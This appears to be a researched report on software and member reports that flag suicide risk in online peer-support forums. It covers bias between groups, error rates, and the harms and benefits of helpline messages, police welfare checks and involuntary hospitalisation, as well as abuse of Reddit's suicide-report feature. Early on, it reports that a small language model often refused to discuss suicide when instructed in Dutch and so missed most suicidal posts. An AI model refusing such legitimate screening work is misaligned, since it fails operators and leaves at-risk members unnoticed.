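An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Software that learned mainly from one group's writing may misread people who express distress differently. There is very little direct evidence on whether this happens with suicide flags in peer-support communities. Research on depression is a reasonable place to start, but *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) notes that even there, few researchers have tested language-based software for bias.

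Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half of them Black and half White, matched by age and gender. White participants who were more depressed used "I" more often, a pattern psychologists have long treated as a sign of depression, but Black participants who were more depressed did not. When the researchers trained software on White participants' posts to estimate how depressed people were, its estimates had a correlation of 0.39 with White participants' own ratings of their depression but only 0.13 with Black participants' ratings. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect match.

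Training the model on Black participants' posts didn't fix the problem. That version scored only 0.13 for Black participants, compared with 0.20 for White participants, so an operator can't assume that more varied training data will make errors equal across groups.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that Facebook may be the wrong place to look for these markers. People post there under their own names, in front of family and colleagues, and Black users who expect prejudice may express their distress somewhere more private. If De Freitas is right, the gap could be much smaller on a forum where members use pseudonyms, but nobody in this exchange tested such a forum.

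Dialect can also cause errors. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. The reward models were on average 4 percent less accurate at matching human preferences for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream White English. Many newer screening tools are language models trained with such scores, so they could plausibly inherit some of this bias, though the difference is modest and reward models aren't themselves suicide classifiers.

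The language of an operator's instructions can matter even more. Blum and colleagues asked a small language model with no special training to find the suicidal posts in a set written in Dutch. It found about a third of them when the instructions were in English. When the instructions were in Dutch it found 2 percent, partly because it often refused to discuss the subject. After training on labelled Dutch posts, it found 91 percent. A forum has no good reason to assume that a tool tested only in English will work for members who write in another language.

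Studies using medical records provide mixed evidence on whether suicide prediction is less accurate for some groups. Psychiatric News (2021) reported research by Yates Coley and colleagues suggesting that models predicting suicide may be less accurate for Black and for American Indian or Alaskan Native patients. They explained that people with poorer access to health care have less informative records, but this explanation would not apply to a forum. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports that the software sometimes identified none of the Black patients who attempted suicide, though one test group included only one such patient and another only twelve. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* also found that accuracy varied by race, ethnicity and sex, but most of the differences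 were within the margin of error.

Operators could test their own software with a method described in *HALF* (2025). Researchers remove any mention of gender, ethnicity or age from a post, then create 18 versions that each attribute it to a different kind of person. If the software flags some versions and not others, the writer's stated identity is affecting the result, since the rest of the text is identical. The test is easy to run, but it wouldn't reveal the problems that Rai and Mire describe, because it changes only that identity and not the way the person writes.

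An operator would have to compare error rates between groups of real members to find those problems, and anonymous services often don't know who their members are. Koko, for example, collected no information on age, gender or location in its 2017 trial, so nobody could check whether it wrongly flagged one group more often than others. Asking members for their ethnicity would allow the check, but it would also give the operator sensitive data that many of them came to the service to avoid sharing.

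Unequal errors do more damage when the response is severe. The same software could miss distress in some Black members' posts, so that they wait longer for a reply, and wrongly flag other Black members as at risk. If the operator calls the police because of a wrong flag, the member faces a police visit, which IFTAS considers particularly dangerous for Black people.

### How accurate a flag needs to be

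The acceptable error rate depends on how a flag is used. Suppose a response helps each person flagged correctly and harms each person flagged wrongly. It is worthwhile on balance only if the benefit per person, multiplied by the number of correct flags, exceeds the harm per person, multiplied by the number of wrong flags. With Ruch's software, a response would have to help a correctly flagged person at least 32 times as much as it harmed a wrongly flagged one.

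Consider a forum of 10,000 members, 100 of whom are at risk, and give its software Koko's sensitivity and specificity. These numbers are again only an illustration. The software flags 64 of the 100 and misses 36. It also flags 198 people who are not at risk. What happens to the 198 depends on the response:

| What a flag triggers | What it means for the 198 | Is a precision of 24 percent good enough? |
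|---|---|---|
| A higher place in the moderators' queue | A moderator reads their post sooner | Yes, if moderators have time for 262 posts |
| An automatic list of helplines | They see a list they don't need | Probably, unless it appears so often that it annoys people |
| A private message from a moderator | A stranger asks whether they are safe | Probably, if the message is tactful and easy to ignore |
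| Removal from the conversation | They lose the support they came for | Doubtful |
| A call to a relative | Someone may learn a secret for no reason | No |
| A police visit | Officers arrive at the home of someone who is not at risk | No |

For the last two responses, even the figure of 64 correct flags is too high, because only some of those members would attempt suicide. Nationally, about one person attempts suicide for every six who have serious thoughts of it. At that ratio, about 11 of the 262 flagged members would make an attempt within a year, and very few of them on the night they were flagged. The operator would have to visit more than 250 homes to reach at most a handful of people in time.

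A less expensive intervention can be worth its cost even if the test finds fewer of the people at risk. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation that assumed a specificity of 95 percent and estimated how sensitive a test would need to be for treatment to be worth its cost. The test needed to find only 17 percent of those at risk for a programme that contacts people and follows them up, and 36 percent for a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Spittal and colleagues object that such a test would miss most of the people who could benefit, and they would rather offer every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm a proper assessment and follow-up. A forum can do something similar by pinning its list of helplines where everyone can see it, which doesn't depend on flagging the right people.

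Operators can also add a second check. Suppose a moderator reviews all 262 flags, confirming nine in ten of the correct ones and dismissing nine in ten of the false ones. That leaves about 78 flags, of which 58 are correct, and raises the precision from 24 to 74 percent. But the moderator also wrongly dismisses the flags of six at-risk members, who then get no further help, in addition to the 36 the software missed.

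In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because a moderator who reads the same ambiguous sentence may make the same mistake. A moderator can get new information by asking the member, as Supportiv does before it moves anyone out of a chat, although Koko's experience suggests that some people will deny a real crisis. Koko's software classified a post by itself when its confidence was above 95 percent, and moderators reviewed only the less certain flags. That may be fine for sending a list of helplines, but it would be reckless for making an emergency call, because the software can be wrong even at high confidence and no moderator would have checked the post.

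## What the response to a flag does to the person flagged

A flag affects a member only when somebody acts on it. The response may range from a moderator's question to a police visit that leads to admission to a locked ward. Researchers have studied the mild responses more than the drastic ones, probably because they can easily randomise who sees a list of helplines but would find it hard to justify randomising who gets a police visit.

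### Being asked about suicide

Supportiv's moderators ask flagged users whether they want to kill themselves, and Koko's software asked about suicidal thoughts, past attempts and current plans. The evidence suggests that such questions don't put the idea into someone's head, though many people worry that they do. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults. None found a statistically significant rise in suicidal ideation among the people asked.

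In an experiment in New York State high schools, Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) surveyed more than 2,000 students but asked only half of them about suicide. Two days later, the students who had been asked were no more distressed or suicidal than the others.

This research doesn't cover unrequested contact online. The students knew they were taking part in a survey, and nobody had singled them out for something they wrote. A flagged member is asked about suicide, often by a stranger, because of a post, and may suspect that the wrong answer will lead someone to call the police.

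Some crisis-line users described this problem in interviews with Leigh and colleagues. One understood why the operator had to ask, but felt "very misunderstood" and a little scared when the call turned to whether there was an emergency. Another lived with constant suicidal thoughts and called crisis lines to keep them from becoming dangerous. When operators became alarmed at the word "suicide", this caller had to look after the operators. Both callers objected to losing the conversation they had called for, though neither said that the question made them more suicidal.

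Fear of consequences may also make answers less reliable. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* that people in a study may understate their suicidal thoughts, or stop answering, if they know researchers will act on a worrying reply. They cite one direct test of this, which had mixed results. A moderator can probably ask about suicide without making the member worse, but shouldn't put much weight on a "no" from someone who has reason to fear saying yes.

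### Showing someone a list of helplines

Many services show a flagged person a list of helplines. The largest trial on this subject took place on Koko in 2017 (Jaroszewski et al., 2019). Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app as soon as they arrived. Most of them had no further part in the trial, because the system flagged only 1,580 as possibly in crisis.

All 1,580 participants saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The 805 in the control group then went back to using the app. The app asked the other 775 how likely they were to try the services. Those who didn't answer "very likely" saw a menu of common reasons for not using them, and could tap any reason to read a short, sympathetic reply. Somebody who feared that a helpline would send the police, for example, could read that this almost never happens.

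Among the people in this second group who later answered a follow-up survey, only 21.8 percent had said they were very likely to use the services. The rest gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

| Reason for not using the services | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| They only wanted a chat | 53.1% |
| They feared a visit from the police | 42.5% |
| They found their thoughts too intense to share | 30.7% |
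| They distrusted professionals | 19.7% |
| They had no phone | 13.7% |

The most common reason describes what a peer-support community offers. These people had come to talk to other users, and a list of helplines sent them elsewhere. The second reason shows that fear of involuntary rescue can make even an optional list less useful.

Among the 41.3 percent who answered the follow-up, 48.9 percent of the group that got the extra exchange said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8 percent of the control group, a difference of about nine percentage points, or a relative increase of 23 percent. If no one who skipped the follow-up had used a crisis service, the rates would be 20.5 and 16.1 percent. On that more cautious assumption, Koko would have had to show the exchange to about 23 people for one more person to use a service.

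That is a useful gain from a few lines of text, though it isn't clear which lines produced it. People who read more of the replies were no more likely to use a service, and Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that simply asking people how likely they were to seek help may have made a difference. Many more people reported using a text service than a telephone hotline (18.5 percent against 5.2 percent in the group that got the exchange), so it makes sense for a forum to put text services near the top of its list.

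Koko flagged the people in both groups and showed all of them the list, so the trial measured only the effect of the extra exchange, not the effect of screening. Some of the 39.8 percent in the control group might have contacted a crisis service without being flagged. To find out, researchers would need a third group of people whom the software flagged without telling them or responding in any way.

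Using a crisis service also does not guarantee survival, and nobody knows whether the exchange prevented any suicide attempts. The trial recorded what people said they had done within hours, and some may have said what they thought Koko wanted to hear. People whom Koko classed as high-risk were slightly less likely to answer the follow-up, though this difference may be due to chance.

### Later tests of automated messages

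Koko's next trial, by Cohen and colleagues, has the same limit as the first, because the software had flagged everyone in both groups. The one-minute exercise reduced hopelessness more than a hotline number did, but the researchers measured it only ten minutes later, so the benefit may have been a brief lift in mood. Coppersmith and colleagues mention a trial, apparently this one, in which a short automated exchange increased reported use of crisis services.

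Coppersmith and colleagues then tried a similar exchange on people who would see it repeatedly. They recruited 74 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts, 46 of whom had attempted suicide. For two weeks, the participants answered up to six short surveys a day on their phones. If someone reported more than the slightest intent to kill themselves, a cartoon robot called ResourceBot offered crisis services and responded to their reasons for not using them.

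ResourceBot appeared 221 times to 36 people. They opened it and replied 87 percent of the time, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. Their most common reasons for not using one were that the services wouldn't help, that they wanted to cope on their own, and that it would take too much time or effort.

This may be less of a failure than it seems, because the robot appeared when someone rated their intent above 1 out of 10, and a person at 2 may be right not to call a helpline. The researchers had first set the threshold above 3, but in a pilot with eight people the robot appeared only twice in 369 surveys. A forum would face the same choice of threshold. Hardly anyone will see the list if the software shows it only to people in serious danger, but if it appears more freely, most people will have no use for it and some will learn to ignore it.

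The participants had agreed to the study and knew that nobody was monitoring their answers in real time. They found the robot easy to use and moderately satisfying. A forum member who gets the same message six times in two weeks without having agreed to it might well be more annoyed.

### A message from another person

A reply from another member fits a peer-support community better than a list of outside services. Harvard researchers set out to test this approach on RallyPoint, a social network for American service members and veterans. They planned to use software to flag posts that showed signs of distress, then encourage other members to reply. The trial's registry entry, *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk Intervention1*, lists it as terminated. A companion trial, *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk Intervention3*, offered flagged users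 help in overcoming barriers to professional care. It enrolled 29 people, far too few to detect any effect on suicide attempts.

That is a pity, because the first trial tested something close to what a forum would want to know. In both the Koko trials and ResourceBot, a program sent the messages. A reply from a fellow veteran might do more good, or it might embarrass someone who didn't realise that software had drawn attention to their post.

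The evidence on follow-up phone calls is better. Gould (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, summarises an evaluation of follow-up calls that counsellors made to suicidal callers. Of those interviewed, 80 percent believed the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6 percent said it had kept them safe. However, these people had contacted a helpline first, so they had already shown they wanted to talk to someone.

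*Recruitment of Participants and Delivery of Online Mental Health Resources* describes a pilot trial that found depressed people on the social network Tumblr and offered them mental health resources. The pilot did not settle whether participants found this unsolicited contact intrusive, and the researchers recommend that future studies ask. This is probably the most important question for a forum that plans to approach its own members unasked.

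Experts nevertheless favour personal contact. Coppersmith and colleagues cite a panel of 24 specialists in studies that track suicidal people by phone. About 94 percent agreed that researchers should contact a participant who gives a high-risk answer, within 12 to 24 hours if the danger seems imminent. But in a review of 59 such studies, only 58 percent of the research teams monitored answers as they came in and intervened. The panel made an exception for anonymous studies, whose researchers, like many peer-support communities, may have no way to reach anyone.

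### Approaching someone by mistake

Ruch warned that a mistaken or unwelcome approach could hurt a person's self-esteem. Someone who writes about an awful week and gets a message about suicide may feel that others see them as ill, or that they have failed to hide how badly they are coping. They may also be touched that someone noticed. No study covered here measured self-esteem before and after a flag, so it isn't known which reaction is more common.

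The closest evidence on how the response affects the person flagged comes from Koko. In its follow-up survey, 484 of the 652 people who replied said the bot had done a good job of helping them, and the other quarter said it had done a bad job. Some of the 652 had told Koko that the flag was wrong, but Jaroszewski and colleagues don't report how that group rated the bot. A bad rating could mean that the list was useless rather than hurtful. People offended by the message were also probably less likely to answer a survey from the same bot.

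Koko's designers looked at 245 explanations that earlier users had given for ignoring the helplines. In 13.1 percent, the person said they weren't in danger and could handle things alone. Some of these people were presumably playing down a real crisis, but the designers couldn't tell which ones. They decided not to argue, because telling people they are wrong about their own safety might insult them and put them off seeking help. Any moderator could adopt the same rule. A message like "I saw your post and wondered how you're doing" lets the member say that nothing is wrong.

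A forum whose members had agreed to a trial could test Ruch's worry fairly easily. Among members whose flags called only for a friendly message, it could send the message to a random half, then ask both halves a few days later how they felt about themselves and the forum. It would have to exclude anyone who seemed to be in immediate danger.

### Removal from the chat and calls to relatives

Nobody knows much about how removing a member from a conversation or phoning their family affects them. A member who loses sympathetic listeners when they most need them could plausibly feel rejected, no matter what is on the web page they are sent to. An operator that removes people for their own safety should at least ask some of them afterwards whether they felt safer.

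The 988 Lifeline, the main American crisis line, recommends involving loved ones as an alternative to calling the police if the caller cooperates. In *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024), it also warns that relatives and others in the home can react dangerously when the police arrive, for example when a young person hasn't told their parents that they are LGBTQ or when someone has a violent partner. A moderator who phones a teenager's home without asking first takes the same risk, and knows less about the family than a counsellor who has just spent half an hour talking to the caller.

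### How often helplines send help without consent

Peer-support communities rarely publish figures on involuntary rescue, so the best evidence comes from helplines. The 988 Lifeline tells its counsellors to contact emergency services only when harm is imminent or under way and they can't agree on a less invasive plan with the caller. Its 2024 policy requires local centres to identify nearby alternatives, such as mobile crisis teams. Centres must also train counsellors in the harms that emergency intervention can cause: police violence, trauma and shame, hospital bills, and a lasting reluctance to ask for help again.

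The Lifeline acknowledges most of the harms that Trans Lifeline lists, and the "questionable efficacy" of using the police to prevent suicide. It still permits involuntary rescue, for three reasons. Most suicidal people remain ambivalent about dying until the end, and someone who calls a suicide-prevention line is presumably one of them. Severe distress narrows people's thinking and keeps them from seeing other solutions. Psychosis, drink or drugs can impair their judgement further.

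The first of these reasons doesn't apply well to forums. Someone who posts in r/SuicideWatch may be as torn as someone who calls a helpline, but a member whom software flags in a general forum hasn't asked anyone to prevent anything. The policy also assumes that a counsellor has already talked to the person and tried to agree on a plan. A forum operator that called the police because of a flag alone would be doing something the Lifeline doesn't allow its own counsellors to do.

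Estimates of how often the Lifeline uses this power conflict. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reports that the Lifeline's administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health, counted about 2 million calls from 2019 to 2023. Leigh and colleagues, who tried for two years to get such figures from the government, use other sources and believe the true rates are far higher.

| Source | What it counts | Emergency services sent | Sent without consent |
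|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrant, 2019–2023 | All calls in its sample | About 2% | About 1% |
| Vibrant, 2019–2023 | Callers judged to be at imminent risk | About half | About a quarter |
| State agencies, 2022 | Calls to crisis centres, averaged across states | Police 3.6%, ambulance 1.9% | Not recorded |
| The Trevor Project, 2020 to October 2022 | All calls | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The official and critical figures conflict less than they seem. The state figures include centres outside the 988 network and don't separate rescues that callers wanted from rescues they didn't. They are also averages of states rather than of calls, so a few extreme states can push them up. One state reported that 17.3 percent of calls led to a police dispatch, but the median state reported 2 percent. The figures show that practice varies widely between states, but they don't disprove Vibrant's estimate for involuntary rescue.

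Vibrant's own figures are weak too, as its research director admitted to CBS News. They come from a fraction of the more than 200 local centres, some of which reported voluntarily, and mostly predate the 988 number. They don't show how many rescues involved police rather than paramedics. The network has handled 400,000 calls in a month. If the 1 percent figure is right, that many calls would lead to about 4,000 involuntary rescues.

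The two Vibrant rows make the most revealing comparison. Many callers aren't suicidal, so the average over all calls is a poor guide to a suicidal caller's chance of involuntary rescue. Koko told frightened users that emergency rescues happen in less than 1 percent of cases, which is close to Vibrant's figure for involuntary rescue across all calls. But Koko had just flagged these users as possibly in crisis, and if a counsellor agreed that the danger was imminent, their chance would be about one in four. Koko's reply probably persuaded some people to get help, but a forum that wants its members' trust should give them both numbers.

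The Trevor Project, whose crisis line belongs to the 988 network, was the only affiliated service to give Leigh and colleagues its data. Over nearly three years, it classed 3,194 calls as imminent risk and sent help without the caller's consent or knowledge in 270 of them, about 8 percent. Its callers are younger and it may define risk differently, so its rate isn't directly comparable with that of the rest of the network. Still, the rate suggests that a service can take imminent risk seriously and send help without consent much less often.

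### What happened to people who got an emergency response

Leigh and colleagues also asked people what the response was like. Their 210 survey respondents don't represent crisis-line users in general. The researchers recruited by word of mouth and through people they knew, set quotas so that at least half would be people of colour and half would have sought help from a crisis line, and discarded 198 responses that failed their checks. Of the 86 respondents who had received help from a crisis line, 17, or about one in five, reported an emergency response. At Vibrant's rate of 2 percent a call, someone who called four times would have about an 8 percent chance of one. Either the respondents were in unusually serious trouble or people who had experienced an emergency response were more likely to take the survey.

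The 17 people had more mixed views than the report's title, *The Problem With 988*, suggests. Eleven said the response was helpful and 12 said it was harmful, so at least six said both. A person can be glad that an ambulance came and still lose their job over it. Three people lost their jobs, four reported threats of violence from police or other responders, and one reported physical or sexual violence.

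Consent seems to have made a great difference. Eleven of the 17 had agreed to the response, five had not, and one wasn't sure. Five people called the response very unhelpful, and five had a trauma reaction, such as flashbacks or a new fear of other people. These are very probably the same five people who had not agreed, because the three groups match in every subgroup listed, with four trans respondents and two people of colour in each. Five is a tiny number, and those who refused help may have been in a worse state to begin with, but this is some of the most direct evidence that being overruled is itself harmful.

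### Police visits

Police made the emergency response in nine of the 17 cases. One interviewee found out what the helpline had done when they heard sirens, and asked their partner whether he had called the police. Officers on a welfare check may enter a home without warning or a warrant, and if they break the door, the person inside may have to pay for it.

Leigh and colleagues cite estimates that American police are 16 times as likely to kill people they perceive as mentally ill as to kill others, and that such people make up between a quarter and a half of the people police kill. These figures cover every sort of encounter, including those with armed suspects, so they don't give the risk of a single police visit to a suicidal person. Most such visits end without a death. No study seems to compare suicidal people who got a police check with similar people who didn't, so nobody can say how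 many lives the checks save, how many deaths they cause, or how people fare afterwards.

A forum may make a police visit more dangerous by exaggerating the risk. According to research that Leigh and colleagues cite, officers approach a scene more aggressively when the emergency operator overstates the risk. A moderator who repeats a program's "crisis" label as fact could have that effect. A moderator who has to call should say what the member wrote, whether anyone has spoken to the member, and whether there is any sign that the member could hurt somebody else.

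### Involuntary hospitalisation

Some visits end with the person being held in hospital against their will. This had happened to three of the 17 people in the survey. Studies often find that patients do badly after an involuntary stay, and Leigh and colleagues cite one that links feeling coerced on admission to suicide attempts after discharge. These findings are hard to interpret because the patients whom doctors force into hospital are often those in the most danger, so they might have done worse than others anyway.

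*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) gets around this problem by comparing similar people whom different doctors evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some of the doctors hospitalise people much more readily than others, and which doctor a person sees is largely a matter of chance. This makes the comparison nearly as good as an experiment.

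For people whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would send home, hospitalisation roughly doubled both the chance of dying by suicide or drug overdose in the next three months and the chance of being charged with a violent crime. Hospital stays also appeared to disrupt people's work and housing, which may partly explain these increases.

This is much stronger evidence than any survey, but it applies only to borderline cases. The study can't show what would happen to people whom every doctor would hospitalise, and hospitalisation may well save some of their lives. The study covers one county and includes people in psychotic crises as well as people who are suicidal. Still, a member whom a forum flags based on a few posts is much more likely to be a borderline case than an obvious one. If the finding holds elsewhere, an operator can't assume that hospitalisation is the safe choice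 when in doubt.

### Whether some rescues save lives

Defenders of involuntary rescue have a very strong example in the person who attempts suicide during a call. Vibrant's research director, Christopher Drapeau, told CBS News that the service has to respond if that person is injured, so he doubted that it could abolish involuntary rescue completely. Ambulances surely do arrive in time in some cases, but it is harder to say how often this happens compared with how often a rescue reaches someone who would have lived anyway.

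The figures that defenders quote mostly concern crisis calls rather than responses to flags. Psychiatric News' *Majority of Callers Say 988 Lifeline Saved Their Lives* (2025) reports on interviews by Gould and colleagues, in which 88 percent of callers said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. This is impressive even if many of them were wrong about what they would have done. But the interviewers could speak only to people who were alive and willing to talk, and they asked about the call, where the help for nearly all callers was a conversation. In earlier research that Gould summarises, 43.2 percent of callers had suicidal thoughts again in the following weeks.

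Data on deaths are better evidence than opinions. *The 988 Hotline Is Saving Thousands of Lives, US Study Suggests*, from ScienceAlert, describes research that links the launch of 988 to fewer suicides than expected. The reduction was larger among younger people than among those over 65, who use the line less, and there was no similar change in England, which had no comparable line. Both findings make it more likely that the helpline caused the reduction. But the study covers the whole service, so it can't isolate the effect of the roughly 1 percent of calls that end in an involuntary rescue. The rescues might have contributed to the reduction, or the conversations might have achieved it despite them.

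A rescue is hard to evaluate because nobody sees what would have happened without it. If the person survives, the rescue may have saved them or been unnecessary. If they die a month later, it may have failed or made things worse. Few people would accept a trial that sent ambulances at random. But researchers could copy the Allegheny County method, because some counsellors surely call the emergency services more readily than others, and callers don't choose their counsellor. With several years of records linked to deaths, researchers should be able to find out whether callers who happened to reach the counsellors quicker to call emergency services lived longer.

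Whether involuntary rescues prevent more deaths than they cause depends heavily on how many of the people would otherwise have died. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service carries out 1,000 involuntary rescues, that 20 of the people would otherwise die that night, and that responders reach half of those 20 in time. The rescues save ten lives. If lost jobs, trauma and fear of asking for help again lead to one later suicide for every 200 people, the rescues also cause five deaths. If only two of the 1,000 would have died that night, the rescues save one life and still cause five deaths. A moderator talking to someone in the middle of an attempt is plainly in the first situation, and an operator who sends the police because of a flag is much closer to the second.

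## When members report one another

Some people prefer reports from members to automated screening because friends have context that software usually lacks. They may know, for example, that a member jokes about dying whenever a deadline approaches. In March 2020, Reddit introduced a site-wide system that lets users report someone they think is at risk of suicide. Within two years, some users were filing these reports to insult people they were arguing with.

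### Reddit's system

Before 2020, it fell to volunteer moderators to check on Reddit users who wrote about suicide. The Next Web's *Reddit partners with an SMS hotline to help users expressing suicidal thoughts* (2020) sets out the procedure that Reddit added:

1. A worried user reports a post or comment and selects "Someone is considering suicide or serious self-harm". The user can also go to the person's profile and select "Get them help and support", without pointing to any post.
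2. Reddit asks whether the user would like it to reach out to the person.
3. If the user agrees, Reddit automatically sends the person a private message with crisis resources, including the number of Crisis Text Line.

Engadget's *Reddit lets users support one another with Crisis Text Line partnership* (2020) explains that Reddit also offers the text line to the person making the report, because reporting someone can stir up difficult emotions. The 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* describes much the same steps today.

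Some moderators were relieved. In Sjoberg's *Crisis line offers mediation for redditors*, one welcomed an immediate response that didn't give moderators duties they weren't qualified for. Another user objected that speaking freely and finding people who care were worth far more than a referral to a specialist.

The message opens with "A concerned redditor reached out to us about you" and goes on to say that the person deserves help, according to Know Your Meme's *Reddit Cares Abuse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture. It doesn't identify the reporter or the post that caused concern, so the recipient can't tell whether the report came from a friend, a kind stranger or an enemy. Facebook introduced a similar feature in 2015, but Slate describes it as a tool for flagging friends' posts, so the recipient at least knew that the report came from a friend.

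Apparently nobody checks a report before Reddit sends the message. Neither the launch instructions nor the Lifeline's current instructions mention a review, and in 2024 some users got the message almost instantly after posting a comment, too soon for a person to have read it. According to *Reddit currently has a feature titled*, a forum thread about copying the system elsewhere, Reddit sometimes also alerts a community's moderators but gives them no consistent procedure to follow.

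### How the report became an insult

By January 2022, fans of Korean pop music were asking why people kept mentioning the message. One user explained that people sent it to anyone whose comment they disagreed with, as an edgier way of telling them to kill themselves, disguised as concern. Know Your Meme also describes a wave of reports in May 2024 about people who had written nothing alarming. One user got the message right after commenting on how cute thresher sharks are. Many suspected that somebody had written a program to file the reports.

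This evidence consists mostly of users' own posts, and the encyclopedia marks the entry as still under research. The evidence is enough to show that the abuse happened, but not how common it was.

Better research exists on the misuse of Reddit's reporting tools in general. *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment* (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 discussions (2,740 comments) from two forums where Reddit moderators ask each other for help. Harassers filed false reports to get people suspended, filled moderators' queues with pointless reports, and typed abuse into the box meant for explaining a report. One moderator tested a ban with a spare account and found that a banned user could still report posts in the community that had banned them.

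The study ends in December 2022 and doesn't discuss the suicide report. It also can't be used to estimate the share of reports that are false, because Tabassum and colleagues deliberately chose discussions about harassment. But it makes the later abuse of the suicide report unsurprising, since people were already using the report button to harass others. The suicide report also let them send a message to the person they reported.

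Reports are easy to file, and a troll can open a new account in minutes. Reddit also hides the reporter's name from moderators. One moderator questioned the value of a reporting system that protected trolls, while another asked how useful it would be if moderators could retaliate against the people who used it. Both concerns are reasonable. Someone may sincerely report a friend or a popular member only because nobody will find out.

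The message is also an unusually safe way to insult someone, because Reddit writes it. Zhou, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2023), in *Lived experiences of online harm amongst marginalized and vulnerable individuals*, interviewed 25 people who had looked for support on Reddit. Participants said that moderators generally removed openly abusive comments quickly, but that veiled insults often stayed up because they broke no rule. The message sent after a malicious suicide report is kindly worded, but it insults the target by suggesting that they are unwell, and an angry denial can easily look like further proof.

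The insult may be worse for someone who has been suicidal. Anyone can look through a Reddit user's past posts. One of the women in the interviews had posted in a community for overweight people and received bullying messages about it after visiting other communities. Someone who posts on r/SuicideWatch and gets a crisis message during an argument about basketball might reasonably wonder whether the other person has been reading those posts.

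### Remedies and their costs

A recipient can reply "STOP" to end the messages, or block the account that sends them. Both work against harassment, but someone who opts out during an argument will also miss any message prompted by a sincere report months later, when they may be in real danger.

Reddit also limits how often one person can receive the message. Sjoberg reports that Reddit told moderators in 2020 that it did this to avoid sending several in a row to somebody in crisis. The limit protects a single target from repeated messages, but it doesn't stop one troll from reporting many people. Reddit separately limits how fast a user can file reports. That should slow a troll down, but moderators told each other that it also slowed them down when they had a lot of abuse to report.

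The message includes a link for reporting misuse. Reddit's staff can probably see who filed the original report, but the target probably can't. Know Your Meme says that Reddit's reply to a misuse complaint identifies the person who filed the report, but the only evidence for this is a single acknowledgement from March 2022, which lists Reddit's messaging account and one other account. The 988 Lifeline says that Reddit contacts people "confidentially".

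Reddit can then punish the reporter. In a report required by Californian law, Reddit (2024) says it usually responds to breaches of site rules with a warning, then a three-day suspension, a seven-day suspension and a permanent ban. These penalties may deter people who value their accounts, but they do less to deter someone who made an account that morning. They can also punish the wrong person. One moderator in the study tried to report an abusive comment but chose the confusingly named category "report abuse", which accused a fellow moderator of misusing the report button. Reddit suspended the colleague. If people could be suspended over an honest mistake about a suicidal friend, some would stop reporting.

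Reddit doesn't seem to have published figures on how many suicide reports are false, how many people it has penalised for them, or whether the abuse fell afterwards. The wave of May 2024 came more than two years after users began teaching each other to block the sender and report misuse, so those remedies hadn't ended the problem, though they might have reduced it.

### Communities that put a person in between

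Other services have a person read the report before anyone contacts the member it concerns. TalkLife's *What should I do if I think someone is at risk* tells members that trained moderators handle reports about suicide under a special protocol. The moderators may write to the person, suggest local crisis services or remove the post, but they don't tell the reporter what happened. Lex, a social app for queer people, asks reporters in *I saw a post about self harm, what do I do?* to explain where their worry came from. Staff review these reports daily and contact the person reported, and a report never triggers an automatic penalty.

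r/SuicideWatch relies on volunteer moderators. Laura, who was one of about half a dozen in 2015, had also spent more than 15 years volunteering on a suicide hotline, and on first seeing the forum wanted it shut down. She told Slate that she looked in two or three times a day to reply to people, remove bad comments, answer private messages and warn members about trolls. Most people who reply mean well, she said, but "they pretty much do everything wrong, all the time". The rules therefore also forbid preaching, promoting particular therapies or drugs, and posting generic uplifting comments.

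Laura thought almost everyone who posted on r/SuicideWatch had already considered calling a hotline. If she was right, Reddit's automatic message gives members information they already have. A moderator can offer more in a reply, but may take hours to send one.

The American charity Stack Up, which brings military veterans together through video games, has a trained team called Overwatch on Discord, a chat platform. Colder Carras, Bergendahl and Labrique (2021), in *Community Case Study*, describe how it works. If a member writes in the general chat that they have lost their job and feel very depressed, another member or someone from the team may suggest that they post in the Overwatch channel. A volunteer talks to them there, and either of them can propose a private chat. In private, the volunteer asks about suicidal thoughts and, if there are any, about plans and past attempts. The two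 then agree on an action plan, and the volunteer checks in within a few days.

In this system, a worried member makes the suggestion under their own username instead of filing an anonymous report, and the person they are worried about decides whether to follow it. A troll could still make the suggestion sarcastically, but everyone would see who had done it.

Overwatch can call emergency services if it judges an attempt imminent, usually after consulting a board of clinicians. It seeks users' informed consent, and asks for identifying information so that it can carry out a rescue, but IFTAS tells moderators never to ask for personal details for that purpose. Stack Up displays the public support channel on its website, which may put off people who want more privacy.

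Running the team takes a lot of work. Volunteers complete online courses, watch experienced colleagues, practise under supervision and pass a test based on scenarios. Of the 25 volunteers, 15 had finished training. Mathew Bergendahl, a veteran with a clinical qualification, was the only paid member until June 2020, and was in the team's chat room whenever he was awake. When the game World of Warships added a button linking to Overwatch, Stack Up had to hire staff to cover the night.

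The team served 72 people in one year, on a server of about 2,700 members. r/SuicideWatch gets 72 posts in about nine hours. The first 27 people to answer a survey were broadly positive, though two thought the team knew too little about LGBTQ people and one wanted better training. Colder Carras and colleagues had no data yet on whether anyone became less suicidal. They are also not neutral, since Bergendahl runs the team and Colder Carras sits on Stack Up's advisory board.

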